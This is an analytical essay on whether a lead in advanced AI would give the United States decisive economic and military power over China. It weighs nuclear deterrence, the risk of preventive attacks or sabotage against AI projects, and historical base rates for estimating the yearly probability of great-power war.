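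If a follower always stays exactly one year behind the leader, the gap between their economies widens as growth speeds up. While output doubles every four years, the leader's economy is 19 per cent larger than the follower's. Just after a doubling that took one year, it is twice as large. If the next three doublings take six months, three months and six weeks, it is nearly nine times as large. The leader could come to produce most of the world's output without attacking anyone. However, no economy has ever grown like this for long, and mines, power stations and factories might not keep up.

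Aschenbrenner's military argument relies on the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost about 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could make a war just as one-sided. Such a lead might also threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and improved defences could shoot down any missiles that survived. Hendrycks and his co-authors also worry about AI that makes submarines easy to find or missile shields reliable.

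### Why nuclear deterrence would be hard to escape

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon, whose bargaining model explains why declining states might attack, rejects the idea that a lead in AI would cancel a rival's deterrent. AI would have to provide either a first strike that destroys every one of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence, and he thinks both are very unlikely.

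A first strike has to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. AI could help find them, but thousands of machines would still have to work as planned in an operation that no one can rehearse. Suppose the operation has 1,000 steps that must all succeed. If each step works 99.99 per cent of the time, the plan has a 90 per cent chance of success, but if each works 99.9 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 37 per cent. Without a full test, the attacker could not tell which figure was right.

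The defender can also make the problem harder by building decoys and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, even a vastly superior AI would lack the information to predict the result. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to a colleague.

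A missile shield would not be enough either, because missiles are only one way to deliver a bomb. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel long distances. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon is skeptical that AI could detect every such attempt. Mind control is the only capability he has no answer to, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among our five biggest problems if it existed.

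His argument also weakens the one about growth. The United States has a vastly larger economy and arsenal than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade it and has failed to stop its weapons programme. Similarly, China could still destroy American cities even if its economic output were a tenth of America's.

Fearon is more convincing when he argues that an attacker couldn't be certain of success than when he argues that its rival would have time to respond. New submarines and hidden weapons take years to prepare, and China starts from a weaker position than Russia, with about 600 warheads in early 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate. A fast American advance might therefore open a period when Chinese retaliation was unlikely. But the United States would also need time to build the sensors and interceptors that its AI had designed, and even a 10 per cent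 chance of losing several cities would deter most governments. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is less likely than one launched in a crisis out of fear that the other side will strike first.

### Limits on the battlefield

Even if nuclear deterrence holds, AI might decide a conventional war. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argued in 2025 that enemy adaptation and limited supply would reduce the gains from AI. The first large tank attack, at Cambrai in November 1917, illustrates both effects. Britain used more than 400 tanks and advanced up to eight kilometres in a day. By that evening nearly half of its fighting tanks were out of action, many of them broken down or stuck, and Britain had few to replace them. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and soon recovered much of the ground.

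The Gulf War is also weaker evidence than Aschenbrenner suggests. In "Victory Misunderstood" (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle argued that coalition technology was so devastating because the Iraqis made basic mistakes, such as leaving their tanks badly dug in and posting too few lookouts. A more skilful army with the same equipment would have done much better. Chinese forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so no one knows whether they would make similar mistakes.

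Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on balance, because attackers have to cross open ground, where better sensors and weapons can find and hit them. He also thinks the largest military gain may go to the state that uses AI to make its arms industry more productive. Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to reorder military power, but thinks much depends on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. If industrial capacity matters as much as Fearon and Ferguson suggest, China's huge manufacturing base would offset some of the American lead in models.

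Cyberattacks are harder to judge. If each side has broken into the other's systems, neither can be sure its own weapons will work, and Fearon thinks this might make both slightly more cautious. If only one side can do it, that side could briefly gain a large advantage, which could be enough for a war over Taiwan. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on the island. AI could therefore change the risk of war even if neither side gains a decisive lead worldwide.

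### Invention and use

If Jeffrey Ding is right that wide use matters more than invention, even a large lead in AI models would take decades to change the balance of power. Electric motors, for example, supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took about twenty more years to reach half, because owners had to redesign their buildings and methods. Ding and Allan Dafoe argued in "Engines of Power" that electricity changed armed forces just as gradually.

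Ding does not expect China to win by this route. In a 2023 article he found that China ranked much lower on measures of adoption than of innovation, so judging it by its new technology may overstate its strength. The writer Sebastian Mallaby also thinks the race may depend more on which country puts AI to work across its economy than on who builds the smartest model.

Aschenbrenner replies that AGI would be easier to adopt than electricity was, because a company could hire an AI agent much as it hires a remote worker, without rebuilding anything. This is plausible for office work and software but less so for weapons. As Fearon points out, even a brilliant weapon design requires factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree.

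### How a lead could leak away

The United States once lost a lead that looked decisive. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it could not prevent Soviet control of Eastern Europe or the blockade of Berlin, partly because it had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. Its monopoly ended sooner than most American officials expected, when the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb with help from spies such as Klaus Fuchs.

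AI may be easier to copy. A trained model is a file, so a thief who takes it does not have to repeat the training. A rival can also train a new model on the answers of a stronger one, which is called distillation and does not require stealing the file. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the capability China produces itself from the capability it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other channels. They think distillation deserves the most attention because it may contribute a lot and American companies could do something about it.

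A copied model would not remove the whole American advantage. Kahl's figures imply that the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China if both countries had the same model and used their computing power in the same way.

So far, followers have kept up well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated in September that open models were about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they could complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. But past success in copying may not continue. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a reprint of a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, notes that some experts expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned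 in November that the Chinese lag could reach nine months.

A breakthrough can even help the rival. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt cite HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which was so advanced that it made the rest of Britain's fleet obsolete. Germany could then compete to build the new type of ship from a nearly equal start. A new and much cheaper way of training AI could likewise erase the advantage the United States gets from its lead in chips.

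### The CNAS scenarios

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines what would follow. It describes its method as "informed speculation". The study identifies five ways in which AGI could shift power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of all these. The last two could easily weaken the leading country, for example if it lost control of its own systems or if mass unemployment divided its voters.

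CNAS then considers four phases.

| Phase | What it would mean for a decisive lead |
|---|---|
| Both states are pursuing AGI | Neither has one, and each can still hope to catch up |
| One state is close to AGI | The other has to decide how much it fears what comes next |
| Only one state has AGI | The leader has to turn it into wealth or military strength before the other catches up |
| Both states have AGI | Computing power, industry and adoption matter more than who was first |

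The second column is an interpretation based on the arguments above. CNAS stresses that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because it would have to do useful tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. It also warns that the phases could blur if no single moment marked the arrival of AGI. The two governments might then disagree about which phase they were in.

China may have different goals in AI from the United States. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but does not guide the country's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. If China concentrates on spreading cheaper AI through its factories, it could remain months behind on benchmarks and still gain power in the way Ding describes. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a country that is behind can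 obtain the leader's technology.

### Evidence, conjecture and what to watch

The American lead in models and chips is well documented, as is the slow spread of earlier technologies, but the claims that matter most for war are conjectures. Although there is no known case of AI defeating a nuclear deterrent, no one can show that a much more capable AI would fail to do so.

| Claim | Support today | What would strengthen it |
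|---|---|---|
| AI research by AI will widen the lead | Weak: progress is fast, but the gap has other explanations | The lag on secret tests grows for several model generations in a row |
| The leader's economy will outgrow the rest | Conjecture | Growth in the leading country rises far above its past range and keeps rising |
| Better AI wins conventional wars | Mixed: new weapons often help until the enemy adapts | The side with better AI keeps its advantage for years against a capable enemy |
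| AI can neutralize nuclear forces | Conjecture | A navy reliably tracks all of a rival's submarines, or defences stop realistic attacks with decoys |
| Rivals will catch up quickly | Good for 2023 to 2026 | The lag stays short after American companies restrict distillation |

American companies are already trying to restrict distillation, so evidence on the last claim could arrive within a year or two. If the Chinese lag grows to a year or more, much of China's progress probably came from distilling American models. Evidence about nuclear forces will be much harder to get, because a navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would keep it secret and leave the rival government to guess.

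## Would a rival attack to stop an AI lead?

A government that fears a rival's AI has to act on what it believes, since it cannot see most of what happens inside the rival's laboratories. Chinese leaders might attack American AI if they thought it was about to cancel their nuclear deterrent, even if James Fearon is right that AI will not do so. Karl Mueller, who studies deterrence at the American research organization RAND, argues in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for peace than how quickly it arrives.

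A preventive attack on AI could mean corrupting a training run, assassinating researchers or firing missiles at a data centre. Some authors call such attacks "pre-emptive", but strictly that word means striking first when an enemy is about to attack.

### What a government would have to believe

AI could create an extreme commitment problem, because a state that dominated all its rivals could break its promises without being punished. Even so, it makes sense for a rival to attack before that happens only if it holds several beliefs at once.

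Suppose a government thinks that its rival's project will bring a decisive lead with probability *P*, and that the rival would then use the lead to subjugate it with probability *T*. An attack would prevent this with probability *S*, but would lead to nuclear war with probability *E*. If the government considers nuclear war twice as bad as subjugation, and ignores smaller costs, it attacks only if

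*P* × *T* × *S* > 2*E*.

The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | *P* | *T* | *S* | *P* × *T* × *S* | 2*E* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried government, missile strike | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.20 | No attack |
| Alarmed government, missile strike | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.20 | Attack |
| Worried government, covert sabotage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.02 | Attack |

In the last row, sabotage is worth trying even though it will probably fail, because the risk of escalation is only 1 per cent. Covert sabotage of AI projects is therefore much more likely than an open strike. It could still lead to war if the victim discovered it and retaliated.

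An attacker also has to choose the right moment. Years in advance, few officials would accept a high value for *P*. By the time the danger is obvious, the rival may have copied its model to many sites or used it to improve its defences, which lowers *S*.

In other chapters of the same volume, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether a faster race would help. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which neither government knows what the other has, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it pushes companies to neglect safety and security. Bargaining theory mostly supports Brundage, as long as the rival sees the shift in power coming.

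Some evidence suggests that beliefs about the advantage of getting AGI first affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises on how the US government should respond to the development of an AGI. Participants who thought the first country to have it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

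### RAND's analysis of preventive war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, combine a list of variables with three scenarios in which the pressure to act early might lead to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the final version of the study, which lists four variables:

- the kind of shift in power that leaders expect
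- how well each method of prevention would work
- what each method would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, which includes the rival making excessive demands once it is stronger

The risk of attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and expect these to come quickly and last. It is lower if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, because a state that is behind can hope to catch up. Clark points out that officials who learn how powerful AI might become could be more willing to attack.

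Burdette and Demelash conclude that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start such a war to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

The paper's variables suggest why a state that already has AGI would be more likely to attack than one that is behind. The state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival on the basis of a forecast. The state with AGI knows what the technology can do and may have gained better weapons and cyber tools from it. Because its target is weaker and has not finished its own project, an attack would also do the attacker less harm and be more likely to work. On this reasoning the United States, as the current leader, would be the more likely attacker, although most discussion of the subject concerns a desperate China.

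China might not want to stop American progress. Karl Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, copy the technology and then put it to better use. In that case, an attack on American laboratories would destroy the technology China was trying to steal.

### More pessimistic views

Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks the risk of war is significant. He applies two of Fearon's explanations for war, private information and commitment problems. Satellites can show how large a data centre is but not which algorithms it runs, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. Delaney worries more about commitment problems, because he thinks a state that alone had superintelligence would have a more than 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage.

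A reader who had studied the same question replied that the chance was below 10 per cent. If the alarmed government in the table lowered *P* from 0.8 to 0.1, the left side would fall to 0.04 and the government would no longer attack. Another reader expected foreign governments to see even superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to Americans who want to race to superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. They see only three ways to avoid this danger. The rivals could be unaware of what is at stake, but that contradicts the second assumption. The project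 could stay secret, but that is very unlikely given its size. Or the rivals could believe they might win the race themselves, but that means the United States might lose.

This is a good argument against racing, but it does not show that war is likely, because Katzke and Futerman adopt the two assumptions without defending them. They suggest that one nuclear power might dare to attack another because it hopes to keep a cyber or conventional attack limited. They note that this hope could make an attack more likely.

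Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take a position between these two and RAND. They doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, and they think leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The second reason is already getting weaker, since the White House calls its talks with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself faster and faster.

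### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by secretly spoiling training runs and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. If every government believed this, none would gain by racing ahead. They say MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

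Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND disputed this in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Michael Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also says there is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and that intelligence about it would be too unreliable to justify a war. Finally, he argues that a state that reached superintelligence quickly could block the attack meant to deter it, so the threat of attack might encourage racing.

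A government that attacked whenever its intelligence agencies reported a bid for dominance could usually be acting on a false alarm. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a rival makes a real bid. The agencies detect 90 per cent of real bids, but also raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the years without one. They would then raise a correct alarm in 1.8 per cent of years and a false one in 4.9 per cent, so almost three-quarters of alarms would be false.

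China might have accurate information about an American breakthrough and still not regard it as a threat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American AI policy institute IAPS, expects Chinese spies to follow American projects closely because the projects' security is too weak to keep them out. It adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China did not see the threat, it would be less likely to attack, but the deterrent that MAIM depends on would also be gone.

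Mazarr's most important objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, which is to make a first strike pointless. MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first, on evidence that both will find ambiguous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also doubt that the threat would stop AI from advancing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep the threat of attack but tie it to an agreed ban. Members could use narrowly targeted strikes against a state that was building superintelligence, as a last resort after diplomacy failed. A shared definition of a violation would make it clearer what would trigger a strike, but bombing a nuclear power would not be much safer.

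Data centres are already targets in ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But Iran was already at war with the United States, and the centres were in countries without nuclear weapons, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether China would bomb data centres in Virginia.

### Taiwan's chip factories

China could slow American AI without attacking the United States. A blockade of Taiwan or an attack on its chip factories would cut off much of the supply of advanced chips, and China would not need to find any secret AI project to do this. Rendall and colleagues think the AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

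A blockade of Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American project that was close to success, because American companies could keep using the chips they already had. It would do more damage in a race that lasted for years. It would also hurt China, whose own companies want Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, though that harm will shrink as China's domestic chips improve. If American companies moved enough chip production home, China would gain less by attacking the island, but the United States would also have less reason to defend it.

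AI could become a target in a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons. Karl Mueller notes that either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Someone who has already estimated the probability of a war over Taiwan should therefore treat chips as one influence on that estimate rather than add a separate probability for a war over chips.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

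The United States was once in the position that Burdette and Demelash consider most likely to lead to preventive war. It had a nuclear monopoly and knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb. Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a realistic United States would destroy the nuclear programme of any country it did not trust. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany.

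The United States did not attack, partly because it did not expect to win quickly. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not force a surrender. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

American officials also thought they had more time. In 1948 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, four years later than it did. Many Americans also found the idea of a surprise attack repugnant. In September 1950, after his navy secretary publicly suggested starting a war for the sake of peace, President Harry Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

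Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* offers an explanation that fits this case. It examines twelve shifts in power among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and finds that the declining state's military strategy predicted most of the outcomes. Declining states tended to fight if they planned for a fast war of manoeuvre, but not if they expected a long war of attrition. American planners in the late 1940s expected a long war. Twelve cases is a small sample, but the finding is worrying for AI because a cyberattack on a few data centres might look quick and easy.

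The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, even though the Soviet Union could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, whereas China could today. This counts against the view that a leading state will fight to keep its lead. But the comparison is imperfect, because a state with AGI might have the quick path to victory that the United States lacked in 1949.

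Later cases also suggest that a state's decision to attack depends more on the risks of attacking than on how much it fears its rival. In 1963, President Kennedy's envoy asked Moscow about joint action to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested, and the United States did not attack alone. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, when it could do so at little risk.

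### How to make an attack less likely

The alarmed government in the table would call off its missile strike if *T* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, if *S* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, or if *E* rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Karl Mueller divides the available policies into three similar groups: reassuring rivals, protecting AI projects and threatening to retaliate.

Protection has the fewest drawbacks. The RAND study that Clark quotes recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that progress does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes centring American policy on such resilience and on defences against a rival's AI weapons, whoever wins the race. Most of these measures do not threaten anyone, but they are expensive, and an attacker can still target whatever remains unprotected.

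Retaliation works best against open attacks. A victim cannot punish a cyberattack without knowing who was responsible. Retaliation in kind also may not deter a state that is losing the race. Such a state might be willing to let the United States damage its weaker AI industry in exchange for damaging the stronger American one.

Reassurance addresses the commitment problem most directly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Rivals have reason to doubt promises made now. The penalty for breaking them, such as a damaged reputation or lost money, may seem large today but mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. American intentions could also change with a new president or with the temptation of overwhelming power.

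Patell and Guest therefore consider measures that would make American aggression difficult as well as damaging to the United States. For instance, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how its AI models behave, or change who may authorize war. They accept that such measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain of both American dominance and American hostility. But real governments are less certain, and some reassurance may be enough. The arithmetic above supports this, because the alarmed government gives up its attack while still putting the chance of American aggression at 40 per cent.

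Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, so he would combine them with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and greater resilience. His plan also depends on superintelligence arriving, as he expects, in many small, uneven steps. If it came in a sudden leap, the two countries would be under the most pressure to break their promises when those promises were most needed.

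These policies can undermine one another. For example, the United States could reassure China by giving up some of the protection that shields US data centres from attack. Mueller adds that foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so a reputation for restraint takes a long time to build.

Whether the two countries could agree to stop racing depends on how much they value winning. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation brings the most growth, but whatever one country does, the other does better by sabotaging it. Adding "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the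 other to race.

Changing one number can turn one game into the other. Suppose each state gets 4 points if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If racing alone is worth 5, each state should race whatever the other does. If it is worth only 3, each should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think winning is worth less than it seems, because the winner might lose control of its AI or see its own democracy collapse. Root likewise finds that cooperation becomes possible once the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse and loss of control.

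Even in a trust dilemma, each side needs evidence that the other is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of Kreps and colleagues, are more doubtful, because military and civilian AI are often the same and inspectors would have to see military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that would make military systems recognizable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Such standards might work for weapons, but they would not reveal how a government planned to use a general-purpose model that a company had trained for its customers.

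## From historical tallies to a yearly probability of war

No dataset records what leaders would believe about a rival's AI, so forecasters usually start from how often great powers have fought and adjust from there. An obvious starting figure is Allison's count of 12 wars in 16 rivalries. Converting it into a yearly probability is simple algebra, but the result depends on choices that the historical record doesn't settle. Different choices can put the probability of war over a decade anywhere from 6 to 58 per cent.

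### How much sixteen cases can show

If every rivalry between a rising and a ruling power has the same probability of ending in war, then 12 wars in 16 cases give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 48 to 93 per cent for that probability. The cases are therefore consistent with war being about as likely as not, and with it being almost certain. The Harvard team's claim to have found every case does not narrow the interval, because a forecaster is estimating the risk in a seventeenth case, and the first 16 could have turned out differently.

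Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent. The Second World War accounts for two of the twelve violent rivalries. England or Britain appears in eight of the sixteen cases, so one country's geography and habits affect half the list. Earlier wars also helped cause later ones. Germany took Alsace and Lorraine from France in 1871, which embittered relations until 1914. The 1919 settlement then left Germany with grievances that Hitler used.

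No one knows how many independent cases the list is equivalent to. If it were eight, with the same share of wars (6 of 8), the interval would run from about 35 to 97 per cent. Neither interval accounts for disputes over how to code the cases, which can lower the share to around half.

### From a share to a yearly rate

If the risk of war is constant at a rate *h* per year, the chance of peace for *T* years is e^(−*hT*). Setting this equal to 1 − *P*, where *P* is the share of episodes that ended in war, gives

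*h* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *T*.

With *P* = 0.75, *h* is about 4.6 per cent a year if an episode lasts 30 years, 2.8 per cent if it lasts 50 and 1.4 per cent if it lasts 100. The chance of at least one war in the next ten years, 1 − e^(−10*h*), is then 37, 24 or 13 per cent. The assumed episode length, *T*, alone changes the forecast almost threefold. The top of the confidence interval for *P* with 30-year episodes gives 58 per cent for the decade, and the bottom with 100-year episodes gives 6 per cent.

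Harvard's list leaves *T* uncertain. It dates some cases only as "early 20th century", and it is hard to say in which year a state began to threaten another's position. China's rise could be dated from its economic reforms in 1978, from the 1990s, or from around 2010, when American officials began to worry about it more.

Long cases with several wars are a bigger problem. Harvard lists the rivalry between France and Great Britain as one case that ended in war, though it contained four wars between 1689 and 1763. One war in 74 years is a rate of 1.4 per cent a year. But a hazard rate covers only years of peace, and by the usual dates France and Britain were at peace for only about 39 years between the first of these wars and the last. Three new wars began in that time, a rate of 7.7 per cent a year. Counting every war and leaving out the years of fighting makes the rate more than five times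 as high.

In the formula, *T* is the length of the window in which a war could have happened, not the time that passed before one did. At a hazard of 2.8 per cent, rivalries with a 50-year window would spend an average of only about 27 years at risk, because many would reach war early. Someone who measured the time until each rivalry ended or led to war, and used that 27-year average as *T*, would get 5.1 per cent, nearly double the right answer. Dividing the number of wars by the total years at risk would be safer, but it would require start and end dates for all sixteen cases, and historians would argue about most of them.

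The constant rate *h* is a simplification. Power transition theorists expect the risk of war to rise near parity, and bargaining theorists expect it to jump when power shifts quickly. Because *h* averages over dangerous and quiet years, it suits a forecast for a whole decade better than one for a particular year.

### Starting from the peace since 1945

Neither of Harvard's two cases since 1945 ended in war, but two cases are too few to put the risk at zero, and they are weak evidence that it has changed. If 75 per cent of such cases still ended in war, there would be about a 6 per cent chance of both staying peaceful. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the share ending in war runs from zero to 84 per cent.

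To get a usable figure from a count of zero, a forecaster has to add a prior, which is a belief about the rate of war formed before looking at the record. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary cases, one with a war and one without, so 0 of 2 becomes 1 of 4, or 25 per cent. Over episodes of about 40 years, that is 0.7 per cent a year.

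The same method works on years, such as the 73 without a great-power war since the fighting in Korea ended in 1953.

- With a uniform prior on the yearly chance, the estimate is 1 / (73 + 2), or 1.3 per cent.
- With the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high rates, it is 0.5 / (73 + 1), or 0.7 per cent.

The uniform prior gives an estimate twice as high as the Jeffreys prior does from the same 73 years. The record contains no wars, but the uniform prior in effect adds one and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. Neither prior is realistic. The uniform prior, for example, treats a 90 per cent chance of great-power war every year as just as plausible as a 1 per cent chance.

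Starting the count in 1953 also guarantees a total of zero, because the last war ended that year. Starting in 1945 gives one new war in 78 years of peace, or 1.3 per cent a year without any prior. The United States and the People's Republic of China have fought one war against each other, in Korea, and have had about 74 years of peace since 1949, which gives 1.4 per cent a year. This is the closest reference class available but also the smallest, and with a single event the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to about 7 per cent.

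A more realistic prior would reflect the argument over whether 1945 was a structural break. A forecaster might think it equally likely that the old rate of systemic wars, 2 per cent a year, still holds and that it has fallen to 0.5 per cent. The chance of 81 years without a systemic war is 19 per cent at the old rate and 67 per cent at the lower one. After seeing those years, the forecaster should put the chance that the old rate still holds at 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.67), or about 23 per cent. The average of the two rates, weighted by the updated probabilities, is 0.8 per cent a year.

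The table also includes rates from studies of pairs of states. The figures come from unrounded numbers, so some rows that show the same yearly rate differ slightly over ten years.

| Count | Assumption | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 12 of 16 | Episodes last 30 years | 4.6% | 37% |
| Harvard, 12 of 16 | Episodes last 50 years | 2.8% | 24% |
| Harvard, 12 of 16 | Episodes last 100 years | 1.4% | 13% |
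| Harvard after 1945, 0 of 2 | Uniform prior, 40 years | 0.7% | 7% |
| No great-power war since 1953 | Uniform prior | 1.3% | 13% |
| No great-power war since 1953 | Jeffreys prior | 0.7% | 7% |
| No systemic war since 1945 | Even odds on rates of 2% and 0.5% | 0.8% | 8% |
| United States and China, 1 war since 1949 | None | 1.4% | 13% |
| Great-power pairs at parity, no overtaking, 4 of 18 | 20-year periods | 1.3% | 12% |
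| Great-power pairs with an overtaking, 12 of 26 | 20-year periods | 3.1% | 27% |
| All pairs of states, 1816–1965 | None | 0.04% | 0.4% |

The estimate in the last row is far too low for two rival great powers. The three rows on great-power or systemic war since 1945 or 1953 cover wars between any of the great powers, not just the United States and China. If that pair accounts for half of the remaining risk, those estimates should be halved. The rows for pairs at parity don't need this correction, but most of the wars in those rows happened before nuclear weapons, and a world war is counted once for each pair of opponents.

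A starting rate of about 1 per cent a year is defensible for war between the United States and China, with 0.4 per cent as a reasonable low figure and 3 per cent as a high one. Over ten years, these rates give probabilities of about 10, 4 and 26 per cent respectively. The Harvard figure could support a higher estimate only if its episodes were short and the risk of great-power war did not change after 1945.

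### Published forecasts of great-power war

Stephen Clare also starts from a count in *Great power conflict*, a guide published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours in 2023 and since revised. At the old rate of 2 per cent a year, at least one great-power war would be about 80 per cent likely over the next 80 years. Clare considers this estimate naive because the risk varies over time, and nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions may have lowered it. But Clare thinks luck also played a part in the peace, and estimates about a one-in-three chance of a great-power war before 2050, with 10 to 50 per cent as a reasonable range.

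Clare's one-in-three chance of war over about 25 years works out to 1.6 per cent a year, only a fifth below the naive rate. Clare's range of 10 to 50 per cent corresponds to about 0.4 to 2.8 per cent a year, which is similar to the range above but covers all the great powers.

Clare gives weight to near misses, which a count of wars leaves out. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it and nuclear-armed American fighters to protect it, but the pilot found his way out in time. In the tallies, 1962 still counts as a year of peace. If there had been five such episodes since 1953, each with a 10 per cent chance of war, the expected number of wars would be 0.5. The Jeffreys prior happens to add the same half a war, but a forecaster who thought the crises were more dangerous would need to add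 more.

### Forecasts of a US–China war

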